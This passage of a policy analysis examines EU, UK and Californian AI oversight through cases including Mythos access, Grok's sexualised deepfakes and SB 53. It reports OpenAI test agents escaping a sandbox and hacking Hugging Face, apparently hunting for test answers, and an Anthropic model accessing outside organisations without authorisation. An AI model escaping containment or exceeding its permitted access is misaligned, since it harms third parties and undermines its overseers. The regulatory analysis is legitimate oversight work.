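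On 29 May Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had then offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected partners. The two sides still had to agree on terms. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and a source told Pisonero Hernández the same in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

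On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 is a more restricted version that Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order had cut off ENISA, while Cisco and the security company Dragos kept access to the older preview. Fable 5 returned at the end of June, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

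The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither side has said which safeguards ENISA's version has. If it refused to attack anything, testers would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights.

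Anthropic declined to comment on the agreement, so this account of its side is incomplete. It had some good reasons to be careful. Schaefer reported in May that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers in order to limit leaks and bureaucracy. Law thought Britain's AISI had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". These concerns could justify taking time to agree on secure access. They are less convincing as reasons to leave out the EU's cybersecurity agency while admitting roughly 200 other organisations, though after 12 June the decision was no longer Anthropic's alone.

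### Why it took so long

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. It had waited 156 days for Mythos from the April announcement, or 93 days from the release of Mythos 5. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had been sharing models with the EU since May, so some of the arrangements probably existed already, and Anthropic was offering a model it considered too dangerous for general release. But ENISA had the same staff and worked under the same law in both cases, and counting from each model's release, it got access to Astra about thirteen times faster.

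One explanation for the delay is that the Commission could not compel access until 2 August, 117 days after the announcement. In May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would use the new powers to get Mythos if necessary. Having those powers earlier might have helped a lot in April and May. But the lack of them doesn't explain why OpenAI cooperated anyway, or why ENISA waited another 39 days after the Commission acquired them.

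The model report is due only when a company places a model on the market, and the Act sets no minimum number of customers for this. Anthropic never put Mythos on general sale, and its first partners were mostly American. Sioli told the Parliament she hoped Anthropic would follow the code if and when it released Mythos to the public, which suggests that the AI Office didn't think a report was due yet. The code recommends limiting access to vetted users as a safeguard, but if those users are outside the EU, doing so can delay the report from which the EU would learn about the danger.

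A lawyer could argue that the duties had already begun. Anthropic had set a price for Mythos and partners were using it on real software, which suggests it was more than a prototype. If a partner used it in a European office, Anthropic may have placed it on the EU market. Article 55 also covers risks from development, and the code's signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life. But nobody has settled how many European users a model needs before it counts as placed on the market, and the AI Office would have had to establish that the duties applied before it could require a report.

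The AI Office's small size made its work harder. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, though some coverage gives that figure for the whole office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small unit has less time to design secure access or negotiate terms, and developers may take it less seriously. But ENISA did the testing, and it got Astra in a week despite the office's size.

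The Commission's lack of enforcement powers for most of the period best explains the wait until June, and the American order explains some of what followed. Because the Commission lacked those powers, the placing-on-the-market rule probably mattered less in this case. The rule will matter more from now on, because a developer can still keep its next hacking model off the European market even though the Commission now has its powers and can hire more people.

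ENISA's access rested on a voluntary agreement. Anthropic offered a place in its own partner programme two months before the Commission could demand anything. The Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Regnier credited "our constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentioned no legal demand. The approaching powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the Commission has not said so.

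News coverage has confused this point. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* said in June that the Act could not compel an American company to share its model, but this overlooked the August powers. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* later said that Article 55 lets regulators examine models. Article 55 contains only the providers' duties, and the Commission's enforcement powers are in Articles 91 to 93.

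The Commission and ENISA want to depend less on separate negotiations, so they are planning a common approach to access and a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. A platform that developers trusted would remove one legitimate reason for delay, but it would not help if a developer or its government refused access.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 providers received them, roughly one for each member of the evaluation unit. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, found the office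 "very cooperative" before August. The office has said that it still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so companies can expect to discuss problems with it before being fined.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the office also has a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could matter as much as the office's formal powers, because an employee may know about a dangerous model long before its developer has to send a report. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

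In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had read the documents both companies had published voluntarily and judged them insufficient. By early December there was no public sign that it had fined anyone, ordered a model's withdrawal or used its power to demand access.

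The October requests may lead to a ruling on when the duties begin. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which supports the companies' reading. The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers risks from development, and that the victims were outside the laboratory. If the companies' reading prevails, a developer whose model breaks into a European company's computers during a test might not have to report the incident to the AI Office under the Act.

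## The Digital Services Act and Grok's image generator

The EU had a process rule for online platforms before it had one for AI developers. It adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 19 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of important new features before launching them. At the end of 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, discovered that its built-in AI chatbot, Grok, would turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised ones. The DSA applied to the feature without amendment, but it did not stop X from launching it.

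### A duty to assess risks first

The DSA applies its strictest duties to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to assess systemic risks from the design or use of their services. These risks include the spread of illegal content and foreseeable harm to dignity, privacy or children's rights. Platforms must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Each assessment must be specific to the service and consider the severity and probability of each risk.

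Article 34 mentions algorithmic systems but does not single out any technology, and it has no compute threshold. Whether it applies depends on the size of the platform's audience, so the DSA resembles entity-based regulation.

The platform must send its results to the European Commission without undue delay, according to the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union. The public sees them later, up to three months after the platform receives an outside auditor's report. Each platform also needs compliance officers, independent of its operations, who make sure it identifies its risks. But a platform does not need the Commission's permission to launch anything, and it decides, at least at first, whether a feature is likely to have a "critical impact", a phrase the Act does not define.

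The DSA already addresses deepfakes in Article 35, which covers safeguards and suggests that platforms label manipulated images of real people. Labelling makes sense when users upload fakes made elsewhere, but it does little when the platform's own software makes them on request.

### What people did with Grok

X had offered Grok in various forms since 2024, including as an image generator, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), a note from a society of technology lawyers. Late in 2025, X added an image-editing feature. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes how a user could take someone else's photograph and type "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Early on, Musk reposted bikini pictures of himself and Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

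The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. CCDH's AI-assisted count, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, which scales up to about 3 million. The same method gives about 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children.

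The figure for children is based on only about 101 images in the sample, a count calculated from the published totals. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and that range does not account for mistakes about people's ages. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the evidence does not support 23,000 as a minimum.

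CCDH did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. CCDH also counted people in swimwear. The 3 million therefore include some legal pictures, such as those that adults made of themselves. CCDH is hardly neutral either, since X sued it in 2023. But The New York Times (2026) did its own count and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million images, at least 41% of Grok's posts, sexualised women. It also found that Grok had produced more sexualised deepfakes in a few days than other websites had in their collections.

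X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days. On 14 January, Grok's developer, xAI, said it had restricted image editing and would block pictures of people in revealing clothing where such pictures were illegal, but did not name the places. CCDH reported that 29% of the sexualised images of minors were still up, and Engadget wrote that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters later found that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

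### Did X assess the risk?

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. The two main questions in its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether X wrote a special risk assessment of Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. A senior official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had not done this assessment, according to Jones (2026), in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*.

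X's annual reports support that suspicion. Vergnolle examined all three and found that X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, although Grok was part of the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its service or as a "related system" under Article 34. That seems right for the version that replied to posts on X, but the standalone app is a harder case because people can use it without visiting X.

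The case was still open in early December, more than ten months after it began, and the Commission's case against Meta suggests that the wait could be long. On 3 December the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, in proceedings that had started in April 2024. The Commission noted in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that this risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can now reply, and the Commission can impose a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, only in a final decision. At the same pace, X would get its preliminary findings around August 2028.

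The Commission moved faster against the shopping platform Temu, opening a case in late 2024 and fining it €200 million in 2026. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reports that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. If a company can be fined €200 million for a generic assessment, leaving out a chatbot altogether should be at least as risky. But Temu, like Meta, learned this years after it had to write its first assessment.

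### Britain's version

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similar rule. According to *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, a service on which users share content must assess the risk of illegal material and update the assessment before making any significant change. "Significant change" is probably a lower threshold than "critical impact", and the rule also applies to platforms far smaller than X. The assessment duty took effect in March 2025, nine months before people began using Grok to undress strangers in images.

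Ofcom, the British communications regulator, moved faster than the Commission. It contacted X in early January and gave it until the 9th to explain itself, according to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Three days after that deadline, it opened an investigation that covers whether X updated its risk assessment before changing the service. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also tested how X and Grok behaved, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to a Digital Policy Alert timeline. This is a good way to check a risk assessment because the company does not choose the tests.

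In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services that let people share things with each other, and a chatbot that talks to one person at a time may not be one. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported Ofcom's warning that the law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots. Whether the Act applied to the same picture from the same model would therefore depend on which app someone had used to make it.

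By October the investigation had led to one clear improvement, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator then dropped the child-protection duties from the case for now to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had made no finding on whether X updated its assessment, and promised more news before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to block the site.

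### Was the misuse foreseeable?

X had plenty of warning that software could be used to make sexual deepfakes. In 2019 an app called DeepNude, which digitally undressed women in photographs, caused a scandal, and its makers withdrew it within days. Many imitators, known as "nudify" tools, followed. In January 2024 sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X itself. One post got tens of millions of views before X removed it, and X temporarily blocked searches for her name. Two months later the Commission formally asked X and seven other large services how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes.

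There were also warnings about xAI's own products. In August 2025 the company released a video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a journalist at The Verge got a topless video of Swift without asking for nudity. On 18 December, eleven days before the period CCDH studied, the British government announced it would ban nudification tools.

Grok's new editing button removed most of the effort that had held abuse back. People no longer had to find an obscure website and upload a photograph, because the photographs were already on X, along with an audience. This weakens the argument X could make that the button did not look critical because Grok had been generating images since 2024 without an outcry on this scale. X may not have predicted millions of images in under two weeks, but Article 34 requires an assessment of how likely and how severe a harm is, which can be done without forecasting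 the number of images.

This kind of misuse is much easier to foresee than the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says emerged from general improvements. To discover it, a tester at X would have needed only a photograph of a consenting colleague and a five-word prompt. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a chatbot with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A team that small would miss a lot, but it is hard to believe that they could not have thought of this.

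### Why the duty did not stop the launch

One advantage of Article 34's general wording was that the Commission did not have to wait for a law on image generators before opening its case. It opened the case 28 days after the start of the period that CCDH studied. The AI Act, by contrast, needed a new chapter before it could place duties on the developer of ChatGPT. The code of practice for AI developers might not have helped much. xAI has signed its safety chapter, but sexual deepfakes are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

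The duty's weakness is that it depends on the company's own judgement. If X decides that a feature is not critical, or never considers the question, the Commission receives nothing, just as it would if the feature were harmless. A modest fix would be to require platforms to send a short notice of every major new feature, with reasons if they think a full assessment is unnecessary. Officials could then question bad reasons before the launch. They would have to read many notices about harmless features, but very few platforms are large enough for the requirement to apply.

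Still, a completed assessment might not have prevented the episode. A company that rates child sexual abuse material as low risk could have given the editing feature the same rating, sent the Commission its report and launched the next day. The Commission had also been rather easily satisfied. Before the Grok episode, it wrote its first report on systemic risks with national regulators, drawing on data from the platforms themselves. The report found that platforms generally managed their risks effectively, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*.

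X made its main changes in January, before the Commission opened its case, while facing public anger, questions from Ofcom and blocks in two countries. The threat of quickly losing users seems to have mattered more than a possible fine in 2028. A power to suspend new features within days would put similar pressure on platforms, though regulators could misuse it against a platform whose politics they disliked.

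### The nudification bans

EU legislators responded with a much more specific rule. They were already negotiating the 2026 law that simplified the AI Act, and they added a ban to it that has applied since 2 December 2026. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ban's two parts. One prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

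| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | A risk assessment before launching a critical feature | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Online Safety Act, sections 9 and 10 | Services where users share content | An updated assessment before a significant change, and proportionate safeguards | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
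| AI Act, Article 5 (the new ban) | Companies that sell or use the banned systems in the EU | No banned systems, and adequate safeguards in others | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The ban covers small nudify sites and standalone chatbots, which Article 34 misses or may miss. It also removes the argument about whether a feature is critical. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), the system itself must have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, so a provider cannot comply with a well-written assessment alone. But "adequate" is a principle, so even this narrow rule leaves regulators and companies to work out the details. The Commission was consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

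The guidelines will have to specify whether the ban covers pictures of people in bikinis. The ban refers to intimate parts and explicit activity, but many of the pictures in January showed people in swimwear. If "intimate parts" means uncovered ones, the request that started the trend might still be lawful under the ban. A broader reading would cover those pictures but might also prohibit a clothing shop from letting customers see themselves in its swimwear, unless each customer gives explicit consent. Article 34, by contrast, requires platforms to assess humiliating pictures as a risk to people's dignity, whatever the person in them is wearing.

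Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another provision when it had not yet enforced the rules it already had. This argument is strong for Grok on X, where a proper assessment followed by proper safeguards would have prevented most of the harm. It is weaker for a nudify site with a million users, which never had to write an assessment for the Commission. But a prohibition does not make the site's owner, who may be anonymous and abroad, easier to find. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 3 December 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

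The ban has been in effect for only one day, so it is too early to judge. The Commission has started with companies it can reach, and on the day the ban took effect it demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep sexualised AI deepfake apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). Britain is also adding detail to its general duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

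## California's SB 53 and two OpenAI incidents

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies judge their own risks but requires them to put those judgements in writing. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine a developer that does not. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. About five weeks later, an advocacy group accused OpenAI of breaking its published framework. In July, OpenAI's models hacked another company, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

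### The bill Newsom vetoed

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety bill. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to keep them from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, undergo a yearly outside audit. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

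Because reasonable care is a principle, the duty would have covered a company testing a hacking model in 2026, but nobody could have said in advance exactly how the company had to contain the model. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

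Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He had a point, because smaller models catch up quickly. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models.

In between, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a replacement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented the new bill as applying the group's motto, "trust, but verify". One version that the committee described would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but not until 2030, to give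 the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the final law.

Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to the state asking it to avoid duplicating the EU's code of practice, which the company had just said it would sign (OpenAI, 2025). The request was reasonable, but the EU code requires outside evaluators to test models, so California could have followed it and still kept outside checks.

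### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model above the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones have to publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers, whose main duties are these:

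| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Before deploying the model or at the same time |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days of discovery |
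| Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether outsiders test the model, how it protects unreleased weights, and what it does about models that get around oversight inside the company. The law doesn't specify how strict any of these practices must be, so a company can still write a lenient framework.

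Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Falls in a company's share price don't count as damage. An attack that cost hospitals $900 million and injured nobody would not meet the definition, even if it clearly showed what the model could do.

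The transparency report contains basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition is clearer than the EU's "placing on the market", which left officials unsure when Anthropic's duties for Claude Mythos Preview began. Anthropic's partners were third parties using Mythos on real software, so their access would count as deployment in California if the model was above the compute threshold.

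Incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a violation.

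A large developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company barely big enough to count as large, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

Developers had published safety frameworks for years before SB 53, but the consequence of breaking one was mainly embarrassment. The law made it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. This central provision is a clever answer to the pacing problem because the company writes the technical details and can update them far faster than a legislature could.

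Suppose a company promises in its framework that outsiders will spend two weeks attacking a dangerous model's safeguards before release, then releases the model after one week. A state with very few AI experts can win that case, because the attorney general only has to show that the company broke its promise. The state doesn't have to prove that two weeks is the right amount of testing or that the model was unsafe.

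The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A company can defend such a statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the law provides no matching defence for breaking the framework itself.

The law's weakness is that a company can rewrite its promises without anyone's approval, and there is no standard for the justification it has to publish. A developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. A court might hold the developer to the version still on its website, but the law does not settle this. The EU's AI Office can at least object that a framework falls short of the state of the art.

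Holding companies to their own promises also encourages vagueness. A company could break a promise of two weeks of outside testing, but it would probably never break a promise of "appropriate external testing." A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the vaguer promise, although it tells the public much less.

### How developers loosened their frameworks

The leading developers had begun to loosen their promises before SB 53 became law. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers the framework tracks, so OpenAI would handle it mainly through its rules on how people may use its models.

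Google DeepMind had made a similar point two months earlier, when it wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It reasoned that one company's precautions protect society much less if the others take none.

Anthropic's change was the most striking, because in 2023 it had been the first to promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, days before releasing the first model subject to that standard. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that stopping would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

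The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reported in July 2026. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it is not neutral, but the companies' frameworks are public and anyone can compare the versions.

SB 53 came too late to prevent the changes made in early 2025, and it did not prevent Anthropic's changes in 2026. Fear of competitors is a good reason for a company not to bind itself alone, and for a government to bind all companies to the same rules. SB 53 does not do this, because each company follows its own plan and may loosen it when the others loosen theirs.

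Companies can still pause their work without having promised to do so. The Next Web reported that in August 2026, after the hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart, and California had no say in either decision.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

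The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning the company thought the model could help cause significant harm, especially if someone used it at scale.

OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law.

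The dispute was about when the framework required these safeguards. The Midas Project thought the high rating was enough. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had clarified in the safety report published with the model that the safeguards applied when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" autonomy.

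Even on OpenAI's reading of the law, its compliance depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy. OpenAI had to show that the model lacked it, but admitted that it had no definitive test. It relied instead on proxy tests, which measure related skills, and on the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

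Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI's reading was not absurd, though, since safeguards against a model acting on its own matter more if it can do so for a long time. The timing is harder to defend, because a company that finds an unclear sentence in its safety rules should settle the meaning before it releases the first model the sentence affects.

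OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project could not take the matter to court itself. When the state sued OpenAI nine months later, the case centred on a different incident, so no court has ruled on the dispute over the framework.

The statute requires courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes. In court, that might have counted against a company that wrote an unclear rule and then chose the reading that suited it. But OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence and publishing a reason within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to pick its own plan, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

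### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Both companies' accounts suggest that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

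Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. According to the state's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

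Good safety testing was part of the cause. The EU's code of practice requires testers to draw out a model's full abilities, and a tester who leaves the safety filters on may underestimate how dangerous the model is. Rules that require such tests therefore need to be paired with rules on containing the models during testing. SB 53 covers containment only indirectly, by requiring a developer's framework to address models that circumvent oversight inside the company.

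### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which the California Legislature defined as four kinds of event:

| What the law counts | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | The models attacked another company's systems, and nobody was hurt |
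| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Hugging Face reported access to five datasets, and there were no signs of $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

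The third row is the most frustrating, because it describes what went wrong but excludes it since there was no victim. The second row has a similar limit. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened in July, but only if the attack could kill dozens of people or cost $1 billion. For this kind of incident, the reporting duty begins only once a catastrophic risk has caused harm.

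SB 53's exception for evaluations may not cover the kind OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes it. The exception covers a test "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls, and OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, not of escape. A lawyer for the state could therefore argue that the exception didn't apply, but would also need to show that the models had used deception against OpenAI, not just a technical flaw, and that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials took the narrower view that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

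The legislature's stated purpose was broader than its definition. In the law's opening findings, it wrote that reports let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Hundreds of agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack, which is strong evidence of such capabilities. Aviation regulators similarly collect reports of near misses because these are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

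OpenAI told the public about the hack within days, sooner than the law's 15-day deadline would have required. The gap in the law matters more when an incident has no victim who could report it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The requirement to send summaries of risk from internal use came closer to covering these events because it has no casualty threshold. But developers have to summarise only their assessments of catastrophic risk, not incidents. The law also doesn't define internal use, so a company could argue that testing an unfinished model doesn't count. California might have received quarterly summaries that described containment as adequate while agents were escaping.

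SB 1047 would probably have worked better here. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including cases where a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested. The state would still have had to show that the risk had increased, but not that anyone had been injured. In July Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. Pho reported that by September Wiener was saying Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

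### The attorney general turns to older laws

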